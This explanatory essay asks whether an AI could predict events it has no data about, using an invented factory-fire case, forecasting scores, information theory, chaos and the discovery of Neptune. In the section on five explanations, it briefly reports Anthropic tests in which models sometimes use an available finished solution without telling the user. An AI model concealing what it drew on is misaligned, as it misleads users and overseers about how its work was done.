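# Can an AI system predict events it has no data about, and what would an unexplained success show?

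## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

People sometimes claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system predicted an event it had no data about. For example, people credited the chatbot Grok with naming the date of the February 2026 strikes on Iran. Other claims concern events still to come. The OECD's *Unfounded AI prediction of global blackout in 2027* reports that various AI tools have forecast a global blackout on 27 April 2027 without evidence. Assessing such claims takes some probability theory, some forecasting research and a fair amount of practical knowledge about how these systems obtain data.

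In an invented case, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, runs on a server with no network connection. On a Monday, its operator asks when the next serious fire will break out at a certain furniture factory in a distant city. The model outputs "Thursday of next week", and the factory burns on that Thursday. Investigators examine the server and find no camera feed, news item or message about the fire.

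The fire is the *target event*, which is the event a prediction is about, with its time, place and conditions for counting as a hit fixed in advance. If these are not fixed, an operator can turn many near misses into hits by deciding after Thursday whether a smouldering waste bin counts as a serious fire, or whether to include a fire in the warehouse next door or one that starts twenty minutes after midnight on Friday.

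An *unexplained prediction* is one for which investigators have found no route from the information available to the system to the answer it gave. The term describes only what they have found so far, so a prediction can lose this label later if, for example, someone finds a file that everyone had overlooked.

### What "no access" can mean

A *data pathway* is any physical or informational route by which facts about the target event can affect a system's output. People who say that the model had no access to the fire are denying that some such pathway existed, but they may have very different pathways in mind.

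Those who say the system had no data about the event may mean only that it received no sensor data, because no smoke detector or camera in the factory was connected to the server. This is a weak condition, since most of what anyone knows about distant events comes from reports, and a single newspaper article would have supplied the same information as a camera.

They may mean that the system's data contained no record of the event. That also excludes the article, but the system could still give a good answer. Suppose the training text includes an old inspection report on the factory's faulty dust extraction, and the operator mentions in passing that the plant will restart its drying ovens next Thursday after a long shutdown. Neither item records a fire, but together they suggest that a fire is more likely that day than on others. The decision to restart the ovens is a *common cause*, an earlier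 state that influences both the target event and the system's data, so the data carry information about the event. Predicting the fire from the restart is *inference*, which means reaching a conclusion about something unobserved from information the system has.

Or they may mean that the system had no information about the event in any form. In that case, the probability of each possible output is the same whether or not the factory burns on that Thursday. The output can still match the event by luck, but over many attempts it cannot match more often than an uninformed guesser's would, apart from chance variation. Only this condition makes success impossible, if success means doing better than guessing. It is also by far the hardest to establish. Investigators can look for a camera or search the files for the factory's name, but such searches cannot show that nothing in the files is correlated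 with the fire.

The timing of the question also matters. On the Monday before the fire, the fire has had no effects, so every pathway has to begin with a cause, a plan or a common cause that came earlier. If the operator asks on the Friday after the fire whether the factory burned, the fire has already produced smoke, telephone calls, insurance claims and perhaps the question itself, and any of these could have reached the server. A reliable timestamp therefore rules out every pathway that starts from the event if the answer is about the future, but very little if it is about an unobserved present or past event.

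Much of the research on AI forecasting falls between these two situations, because waiting for events to happen is slow. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the usual shortcut, the *backtest*, in which testers give a system information up to some past date and ask it to "predict" events between that date and the present. The testers already know the outcomes, so they can grade the answers at once. But a model may simply recall the outcome from its training text, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out. This is a form of *temporal leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date reaches a system that is supposed to know only what came before. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of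 2023. A model whose training ended before the outcome was known has to reason about the question, while a model trained later may already have the answer in its training data.

### How information reaches a language model

The largest source is the training data. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of openly available web material, public and private datasets, text generated by other models, and possibly some user data. Outsiders cannot search such a mix for the name of a furniture factory.

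The prompt is whatever the user types or uploads. A question can itself be informative, because an operator who asks about a fire at one particular factory probably has a reason for asking. Companies often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude that included Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's knowledge supposedly ended in November 2024.

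Many models can also use tools. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all current Claude models support them, and the available tools include web search and running code. Even with search switched off, the software around a model may give it today's date, the names of files on the disk or notes from earlier conversations. Investigators who inspect only the model will miss these tools and sources of information.

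The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data are said to contain nothing. This date can be ambiguous. Anthropic's overview from April 2026 gave two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6: a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff" of January 2026. Someone who knew only the earlier date would mistake a correct answer about an event in October 2025 for foresight. Paleka and colleagues call stated cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee" and recommend using the release date as the strict upper limit, provided that nobody has updated the system prompt since. If the model in the fire case came out a year before the fire and nobody has changed it since, its training data could include the inspection report but not a report of the fire.

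### Five explanations of a correct answer

If the investigators have only the story of the factory fire, they should check five explanations before considering a sixth.

| Explanation | How it would run in the fire case | What it would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from data the system had | The inspection report and the restart date point to Thursday | The relevant facts are in the data; people given the same facts reach a similar answer; the answer changes when someone removes them |
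| A hidden pathway | A technician's laptop copied e-mails about a planned arson to the server | A file, log entry or connection that carries the fact; success ends when someone closes the route |
| The system's own influence on the event | Somebody read the answer and set the fire on the day it gave | A route from the answer to people or machines able to act on it; success ends when the operator seals the answers |
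| Luck or selection | The model produced dates for hundreds of factories, and people remembered one | The misses, if anyone kept them; a hit rate over all attempts close to that of guessing |
| A false or embellished report | The output was "some time this spring", and a later retelling made it Thursday | No timestamped original, or an original with different wording |

A *hidden pathway* is a data pathway that the people assessing the system wrongly believe does not exist. It differs from plain inference in that the assessors do not know the data reached the system. The two can work together. For example, the laptop might have brought over the oven schedule rather than the arsonist's e-mails, leaving the model to infer the rest. The assessors cannot settle the matter by asking the model how it arrived at its answer, because it may not disclose what it used. Anthropic tests its models on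 programming tasks where a finished solution is accessible from the computer, for instance in a newer version of the same software, and measures how often a model uses that solution without telling the user. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than its predecessor, but still did so sometimes.

If the other five explanations fail, the system may have an unknown ability, some way of arriving at the date that nobody has yet described. Such an ability leaves no evidence of its own, so the case for it can be no stronger than the search that ruled out the other explanations. Even a thorough search would cover only one answer about one fire. That is too little to show a *capability*, which is what a system can do reliably over a stated range of conditions.

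### Measuring how good a prediction is

Luck is the only explanation in the table that comes with a number, the success rate of an uninformed guess. That rate depends on the *base rate*, which is how often events of the target's kind occur. If the furniture factory has a serious fire about once in ten years, a guess that names a single day has roughly a 1 in 3,650 chance of being right. If the prediction was only of "a factory fire in the city", and the city has 500 such factories, there are about fifty fires a year. Spread at random, they put at least one fire on about one day in eight. If a day's error on either side is allowed, the guess succeeds about one time in three. The same fire can therefore be a surprising success or an unremarkable one, depending on how specific a prediction the operator wrote down beforehand.

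Forecasters mostly give probabilities rather than single dates, and the usual way to grade these is the *Brier score*. It is the average of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of fire at one factory, which burns, and 30% at another, which does not, the squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is 0.065. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In this example, someone who declared both fires certain would score 0.5.

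The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The second term remains even when the forecaster is honest, and it depends heavily on how rare the event is. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and states it every time can expect a score of 0.25 when the rate is 50%, but 0.0475 when it is 5%. A low Brier score is therefore not evidence of skill until it is compared with the score such a forecaster would get.

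Meteorologists compared forecasts with the base rate from the beginning. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19, against 0.42 for forecasting the observed frequency of rain, 30%, every time. (Brier's formula counted rain and no-rain separately, so his figures are double those on the modern scale.) *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from the betting exchange Polymarket, giving them only the wording of each question. On questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the base rate alone would have scored about 0.216. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, did worse than the base rate.

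So a model with no search tool and no news can have a small but real edge over guessing, and stronger models have come out since. Three of the four Claude models have listed training cutoffs later than 30 June 2025, so their training data could have included some of the outcomes. But the fourth, Opus 4.1, has a March 2025 cutoff and had the best score of all, so recalled outcomes probably don't account for much of the edge.

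*Calibration* is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events given a probability of about 30% happen, and likewise at every other level. A forecaster can achieve this while knowing almost nothing. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest, looks worse calibrated but is more useful. The second forecaster also gets a better Brier score here, about 0.0085 against 0.0099. Similarly, a model that put the chance of a factory fire in the city at one in eight every day could be calibrated for years without identifying the days on which a fire was more likely.

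The last term, the *likelihood ratio*, is used to compare explanations. It is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version of the theorem in which the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A hypothesis can have a large ratio in its favor and still be improbable. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem*, 3% of a population use heroin, and a drug test detects 95% of users but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. A positive result is 9.5 times more probable for a user than for a non-user, but a randomly chosen person who tests positive has only a 22.7% chance of being a user, because so few people in the population use heroin.

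In the fire example, the likelihood ratio depends on which explanations one compares. Suppose that a system with a hidden pathway would name the right day nine times in ten, and that a system with an unknown ability would do the same. A hit on the named factory is then about 3,300 times as probable with a hidden pathway as with guessing, while a hit on "a factory fire in the city" is only about 7 times as probable. But the likelihood ratio between the hidden pathway and the unknown ability is 1, however rare the fire, so the hit doesn't change the odds between them. To change those odds, investigators need an observation that is more probable under one of the two hypotheses than the other, such as a change in the hit rate after someone finds and removes the technician's laptop.

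## What no inference can supply

A model with no information about the factory fire cannot beat guessing, however intelligent it is. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If the model's data contain a little information about the fire, a related result limits how often the model can be right.

### The data processing inequality

The *entropy* of an event, written H(E), measures how uncertain its outcome is. To compute it in bits, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event certain to happen has an entropy of 0.

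*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(E;D) = H(E) − H(E|D)

Here H(E|D) is the average uncertainty about E that remains once D is known. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when E and D are independent. Suppose a factory has a 50% chance of a fire this year, and an inspector's yes-or-no verdict is right 80% of the time, whether it is yes or no. Knowing the verdict reduces the uncertainty about the fire from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the verdict carries 0.28 bits of information.

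Now let E be the target event, D everything the system has to work with, and Y its output. The inequality applies when E and Y are connected only through D. This means that once D is fixed, the probability of each output is the same whether or not the event happens. In that case

I(E;Y) ≤ I(E;D)

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that D and Y together carry about E in two ways:

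I(E;D) + I(E;Y|D) = I(E;Y) + I(E;D|Y)

The second term on the left is zero, because Y adds no information about E for someone who already knows D. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(E;Y) cannot exceed I(E;D).

Suppose a clerk copies the inspector's verdicts into a database and gets one in ten wrong. The database entry then agrees with what happens 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and carries only 0.17 bits of information about it. No program given only the database entry can recover the 0.1 bits lost in copying.

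The theorem also applies when the data and the event share a common cause, such as the decision to restart the drying ovens. But D must contain every input to the system, including the training text, the prompt and the clock. The theorem also fails if the output affects the event, as when somebody sets the fire to match the answer, because the two are then connected by a path outside D.

If I(E;D) is zero, then I(E;Y) is zero too, and the output is independent of the event. Let q be the probability of a fire and r the probability that the model outputs "fire". The model is right with probability rq + (1 − r)(1 − q), which is never more than the larger of q and 1 − q, the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. If the model outputs probabilities instead, always giving the base rate q yields the best expected Brier score. Training may well give a model the base rate when a naive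 guesser lacks it, which is a real advantage, but the base rate describes fires in general and can't be used to predict when this one will happen.

### How much accuracy a little information allows

Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, turns an amount of information into a limit on accuracy. If a system has to pick one of M possibilities and errs with probability P, then

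H(E|Y) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1)

where h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. For a yes-or-no question M is 2, so the last term is zero.

Take a yes-or-no event with even odds, and a system whose data carry 0.1 bits about it. At least 0.9 bits of uncertainty remain, so h(P) must be at least 0.9, which requires an error rate of at least 31.6%. The system can be right at most about 68% of the time. Other amounts of information give other limits:

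| Information about an even-odds event | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.001 bits | 52% |
| 0.01 bits | 56% |
| 0.1 bits | 68% |
| 0.5 bits | 89% |
| 1 bit | 100% |

When the amount of information is small, the edge over 50% accuracy grows roughly with its square root. A hundredth of a bit per question is enough for 56% accuracy, which a test with a thousand questions would probably detect. So a hidden pathway can carry very little information and still produce visible success.

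How the information is spread over the questions also matters. An average of 0.1 bits per question could come from data that give the right answer 68% of the time on every question, or from data that settle one question in ten completely and are useless for the rest. In the second case overall accuracy is only 55%, but the system can be certain of the answers to the settled questions. Fano's inequality therefore limits how often a system can be right, but it cannot show that one particular correct answer was beyond the system's data.

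Predicting a date takes more information than predicting a yes-or-no answer. If a fire is certain to break out on one of nine equally likely days, naming the right day every time takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. A system with 1 bit could be right at most 60% of the time, against 11% for a guesser. If that bit answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the fire falls in the first four days, the system can name only two different days, one for each answer, and will be right only two times in nine. Naming the right day out of the 3,650 in ten years takes 11.8 bits.

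### Information without contact

A server that nobody ever connected to the factory can still hold information about it. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed a general account of how this happens in a book published in 1956, after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, whenever two events A and B are positively correlated, meaning that p(A and B) is greater than p(A) × p(B), either one causes the other or some earlier event C causes both. If C causes both, it must make each of them more probable and must also *screen off* one from the other, which means that once we know whether C happened, learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of B.

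The mercury in a barometer, for example, drops before a storm because a fall in air pressure causes both. The barometer does not affect the weather, so the storm is just as likely if a faulty barometer fails to register the fall in pressure.

Reichenbach's own example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they share tainted food. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. Someone who hears only that the leading lady is ill should raise the probability that the leading man is ill from 17% to 43%.

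This information amounts to about 0.06 bits, and a simple count of right and wrong answers would not show it. "Healthy" remains the better guess for the leading man even on nights when the leading lady is ill, so the guesses don't change and the hit rate stays at 83%. But a forecaster who states probabilities can use the information, which improves the expected Brier score from 0.141 to 0.127.

The principle concerns correlations, and a single coincidence is not a correlation. If both actors are ill on a particular night, the probability that the food was tainted is 87.7%, but according to the encyclopedia, nobody can be certain that it was. Likewise, one correct date for a fire does not establish that the model's data and the fire had a common cause.

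The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that even a lasting correlation always has such a cause. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), he considers the price of bread in Britain and the sea level at Venice, which have both risen for centuries. In years when bread costs more than average, the sea tends to be higher than average. Yet neither causes the other, and they seem to have no common cause. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, quotes Sober's explanation that each quantity rises for reasons internal to it.

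Defenders of Reichenbach reply that his principle is about probabilities, and that the frequencies in the record need not reflect any underlying probability. This year's sea level is close to last year's, so the figures for successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply might also rule out the theatre troupe example and many other standard ones, because illnesses last for more than a day and so successive days are not independent either. Sober argues that attempts to save the principle fail.

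People who assess predictions don't need to settle this dispute, since both sides accept that two trends may match without any link between them. Suppose bread prices and sea level both rise steadily for 200 years. A guesser who sees only bread prices, and says "high sea" whenever bread is above its average price, will be right every year. But this guesser could have made the same guesses from the date alone, and would do no better than chance at saying whether the sea will be above or below its trend line next year. Similarly, if fires are becoming more common, a model that gives higher probabilities each year will beat a constant base rate, so its score should be compared with that of a guesser who knows the trend.

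Quantum mechanics provides a harder case. Physicists can prepare two particles together, send them apart and measure each along a direction of their choice. The results are correlated even when the measurements are too far apart and too close in time for a signal travelling at the speed of light to connect them. An encyclopedia article, *Common Cause Principle*, notes that no single common cause can account for the correlations in all directions, because such a cause would keep them within a limit, called Bell's inequality, that the observed correlations exceed. Other kinds of common cause remain possible, because theorists have excluded only those that meet extra conditions, some of which no experiment can check directly.

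Entangled particles cannot be used to send a message about a fire from a factory to a distant server, because the statistics at one end are the same whichever direction someone chooses to measure along at the other. But the server could hold information about the *result* of a measurement at the factory. Suppose an arsonist there measures one particle along an agreed direction and lights the fire only if the result is "up". With a suitably prepared pair, the particle at the server always gives the opposite result along that direction, so anyone who measures it that way knows whether there will be a fire. For this to work, someone must have delivered one particle to the server and the arsonist must have made the fire depend on the other, so there is still a data pathway, which starts where the pair was prepared.

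### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system may have excellent data about the present and still have almost no information about an event next month. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially while they remain small. As Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain, an initial error δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

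where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast remains useful for a time

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

This time is the *prediction horizon*. It depends on the logarithm of the measurement error, so better measurements extend it slowly. If errors double every two days, making measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the horizon by about 20 days, because the smaller error takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024) to grow back to its earlier size. Extending the horizon by 200 days would require measurements about 10³⁰ times more accurate.

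In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better instruments cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely, although this formula implies that they could. Palmer (2024) describes the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in the individual clouds within it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Errors at each scale spread to the larger ones. Measuring smaller features therefore extends the forecast by less each time, because the remaining errors are at even smaller scales, where they double faster.

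Palmer illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts low-pressure systems accurately for seven days. Suppose that halving the size of the boxes brings in features whose errors double twice as fast. The forecast then lasts 1½ times as long, or 10.5 days. A second halving extends it to 12.25 days, and the total approaches but never passes 14 days:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14

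The same result follows from a differential equation. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) considers errors whose growth rate rises as a power of their smallness. If the growth rate is aδ^(−b), with a and b positive, the error obeys dδ/dt = aδ^(1−b), and the time it takes to grow from δ₀ to Δ is

T = (Δ^b − δ₀^b) / (ab)

As δ₀ shrinks to zero, T approaches Δ^b/(ab), which is finite. In the exponential case it would have grown without limit.

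The exponential formula does apply to air, but only at tiny scales. For wind of 10 metres a second and features a kilometre across, the relations that Valadão and colleagues give imply that the formula holds for wind errors below about 6 centimetres a second. Errors that small grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every three thousandths of a second. To stay below that limit for one second, an error would have to start about 137 orders of magnitude smaller than the limit.

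According to Palmer, nobody knows whether Lorenz's limit on predicting the atmosphere follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to Lorenz's own model is that it uses an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a different kind of turbulence. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues question whether a finite limit exists in two dimensions. But even if there is no absolute limit, the logarithm makes a detailed forecast for a day many months away completely impractical.

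How far ahead the weather can be predicted also varies. In Lorenz's model, the limit was about an hour for features the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Palmer writes that day-to-day weather is predictable for about two weeks on average, but for longer or shorter from some starting states. Forecasters estimate how predictable the weather is from a given state by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points and seeing how far they spread.

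AI weather models can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Palmer describes a 2023 study in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors a thousand times smaller than usual. The small-scale errors then grew very quickly in physics-based models, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather. Palmer attributes this to the training data, which contain no examples of such growth because small-scale errors in real observations are already about as large as they can get.

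Beyond the range of weather forecasts, a forecaster still has base rates, such as how often thunderstorms occur near the factory in July. Today's measurements add almost no information to those rates. If a model correctly predicted a year ahead which afternoon lightning would set the factory on fire, better reasoning about today's weather could not explain its success. But astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and a manager may schedule the restart of the ovens months in advance. How far ahead an event can be predicted depends on what determines its date, so assessors need to know what caused the fire before they can call the prediction impossible.

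### Events that no earlier state settles

Chaotic systems can be fully deterministic, and the difficulty is then measuring them well enough. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, however, no earlier fact determines when an unstable atom will decay. An atom with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour. If the usual reading is right, D can contain everything that has ever happened and still carry no information about when the atom will decay beyond what the half-life provides. This is why devices that draw on quantum processes are useful for choosing random targets in a test.

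Physicists don't all agree that nature is indeterministic. In pilot-wave theory, hidden particle positions fix every outcome in advance. But under the theory's standard assumptions, no observer can learn those positions precisely enough to predict outcomes better than the usual quantum probabilities allow.

Most events people care about are not single radioactive decays. A gram of a radioactive substance contains so many atoms that its overall rate of decay is highly predictable. Quantum randomness matters for larger events mainly when something amplifies it. A chaotic system does this, and so would an arsonist who used a Geiger counter reading to decide whether to start a fire.

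### Questions a predictor cannot answer about itself

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a different kind of limit, which applies even in a deterministic universe without chaos. The result is narrower than the claim sometimes drawn from it, that a machine cannot predict the world it is part of.

Wolpert starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, whatever those laws are. An *inference device* consists of two functions on this set. The setup function gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it is asked, and the conclusion function gives its yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity could take, there is a setup for asking "Does the quantity have this value?" such that the device answers correctly in every history with that setup.

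Wolpert shows that for any such device, there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. For example, suppose engineers wire a lamp to the device so that the lamp lights up one minute after the device answers "no" and stays dark after a "yes". They then ask the device whether the lamp will light up. Either answer will be wrong, because the lamp does the opposite of what the device predicts. More computing power wouldn't help, and neither would a program that contained the correct answer, because the device still couldn't give it.

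A second theorem concerns pairs of devices. If people can set up each device however they like, regardless of how they set up the other, then at least one of the devices cannot infer the other's conclusions.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the device is part of the universe it answers questions about and that inference means guaranteed correctness. A device that is right 99% of the time about some quantity does not count as inferring it, so the theorems do not limit ordinary forecasting success. The difficult questions are special because they are defined in terms of the device's own conclusions or those of another device. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it, and he remarks that the limits are often not relevant in practice. The theorems rule out a machine that is infallible about everything, but they do not rule out predicting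 the date of a factory fire, unless the fire depends on the model's answer.

### Pathways that physics does not know about

No one can rule out an undiscovered physical pathway that carried information about the fire to the server, so a defender of an unexplained prediction can propose one. A general result makes this proposal especially hard to refute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians have shown that in classical probability theory any correlation can have a hidden common cause if one adds enough unobserved events to the model. But this includes accidental correlations, so the encyclopedia adds that the result supports the common cause principle only if the enlarged model belongs to a theory with evidence of its own.

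The data processing inequality and Fano's inequality hold despite the objection. An undiscovered pathway would bring more information into D, but the output would still contain no more information about the fire than D does. The investigators might be wrong that D contains none. Their claim rests on an inventory of known pathways, such as cables, radio and people with laptops, and that inventory depends on physics as well as on how carefully they looked. Wolpert's theorems also hold, because they assume no particular laws of nature. He notes that they would apply even to oracles, hypothetical machines more powerful than any computer.

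The conclusions about quantum events are more open to revision. In quantum theory, nothing earlier determines when a decay occurs, and entangled particles cannot carry messages. A successor theory could overturn these claims, because experiments support quantum theory very well but don't show that it is logically necessary.

Whether a new pathway would overcome the limit set by chaos depends on what it carried. Finer measurements of the present would still extend the forecast only slowly. Information from the fire itself would make the horizon irrelevant. But for a prediction made on the Monday before the fire, that information would have to travel backwards in time, which is a much larger claim than the existence of an unknown kind of radio.

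An unknown pathway would also have to change something in the machine. A language model's output depends on its numerical weights, the text it receives and the random numbers the software uses to choose among likely words. If investigators save all three, rerun the model on the same hardware and get the same answer, any information in the answer was already in what they saved. They could then look for it there without knowing what physical process put it there. This is harder with large commercial systems, because small rounding differences can change the output between runs and outsiders usually have no access to the weights.

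## What inference can recover about unobserved events

When a system's data contain information about something unobserved, careful reasoning can recover much of it. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used small errors in the predicted positions of one planet to work out where to look for another that nobody had recognised. He later used the same method to predict a planet that does not exist.

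### Neptune and Vulcan

After Uranus was discovered in 1781, astronomers found that it strayed from every orbit they calculated for it. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes the explanations they proposed, including inaccurate old observations, a collision with a comet, a medium that slowed the planet down and a massive moon. None of these fitted the record. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law of gravity, so he looked for a planet.

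Le Verrier began by removing the effects of Jupiter and Saturn from the record. The errors that remained by the 1840s were around 50 to 100 arcseconds, which is less than a thirtieth of a degree.

He then had to reason backwards from the errors to their cause. Astronomers had fitted the orbit of Uranus to observations that the unseen planet had already disturbed, so he had to correct that orbit and find the new planet at the same time. This gave him seven unknowns. A further difficulty was that a heavy planet far away can have much the same effect as a lighter one nearby. To get started, he placed the planet in the plane of the Earth's orbit, close to which the other planets move, and took its distance from the Titius–Bode rule,

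a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

which matched the distances of the known planets fairly well. Here a is in astronomical units (AU), and one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. Uranus has n = 6, so the next planet should have n = 7 and a distance of 38.8 AU. Le Verrier then adjusted the unknowns until the calculated positions of Uranus came as close as possible to the observed ones.

Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, received Le Verrier's predicted position by letter on 23 September 1846. That night he and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the stars in the region with a new chart and found one that was not on it. By the next night it had moved. Its longitude, measured around the Sun, was 326°57′. Le Verrier had predicted 325°58′, an error of 59 arcminutes, or just under one degree. (Le Verrier later put the error at about 52 arcminutes, according to *Game of Orbits*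 (2018).) A random guess would come that close about one time in 180.

The rest of the prediction was much less accurate, as Krajnović's figures show:

| | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Sun in 1846 | 33 AU | about 30 AU |
| Average distance from the Sun | 36.2 AU | 30.1 AU |
| Time to go once round the Sun | 217 years | 165 years |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
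| Mass, as a fraction of the Sun's | 0.00011 | 0.00005 |

*Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) recounts that Le Verrier also gave limits of about 207 and 233 years for Neptune's orbital period. The true value lies well outside them.

Because the orbits differed so much, the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident". Krajnović thinks it was more than luck. Any calculated orbit that accounted for the errors in Uranus's position had to come near Neptune's real orbit in the years when Neptune was disturbing Uranus most. The data therefore contained a good deal of information about where Neptune was in those years and much less about the rest of its path. If observers had waited forty years and then used the same predicted orbit, they would have pointed their telescopes well over ten degrees away from the planet.

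Le Verrier then returned to Mercury, which had a similar problem. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts. In 1859 Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet, or a belt of asteroids, inside Mercury's orbit. Later that year an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a small black dot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and in January 1860 announced the discovery of Vulcan, which supposedly circled the Sun in 19 days and 17 hours. Another astronomer said he had been watching the Sun through a stronger telescope at the time and had seen no dot. No planet crossed the Sun on the dates Le Verrier predicted, but astronomers were still looking for Vulcan during eclipses in 1908. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for all 43 arcseconds without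 an extra planet.

The method failed with Mercury because it assumes the law of gravity is correct and attributes errors in an orbit to an unseen body, so it can only produce an unseen body even when the law is wrong. Such errors are about as probable under a slightly different law as under an unseen planet, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1 until someone looks for the planet. In Berlin, two people with a good star chart were able to do this for Neptune in one night. Finding Neptune made Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, more believable, but it was only one success, and the assumption that the law was correct held for Uranus but not for Mercury.

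### Facts that no training document states

A language model can also use many weak clues to infer a fact that none of them states. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning* when the clues appeared in the model's training but not in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, after training a model on text that said outright that a fictional chatbot always answers in German. When prompted as that chatbot, the model answered in German. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that a model could work out a fact that the new training text never stated.

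The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They then *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-3.5, meaning they trained the finished model further on new examples. A typical example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The training task also included compass directions, although the paper's summary mentions only distances. Every named city was at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so that the model could not just infer the coded city's location from a nearby city. The researchers also added some noise to the distances. They used 5,045 examples for each coded city, 25,225 in total, and trained the model on each one once.

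The distances in these examples are enough to locate the city. A city known only to be 16,900 km from Sydney could lie anywhere on a large circle. A distance from a second known city leaves at most two points where the circles cross, and a distance from a third will usually decide between them. If the distances are noisy, it takes more examples to reach the same precision. The training examples didn't name the city, so the model had to supply the name from what it already knew about geography.

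After the training, the researchers asked the model which city the code name stood for. They gave it no distances in the prompt and did not let it write out its reasoning. Ten separately trained models named the right city 56% of the time on average. The model could also answer further questions, such as which country the city was in. When asked to choose a typical food from options that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

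The 56% figure means little without a baseline. The original GPT-3.5 would be easy to beat, because it often refuses to answer such questions. The researchers therefore measured how often the trained model gave the same answer when they asked about a different code name. A model that had learned which five cities were involved, but not which code name belonged to which city, would be right one time in five. The trained models did consistently better than this baseline. The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples directly into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which essentially failed to identify the cities.

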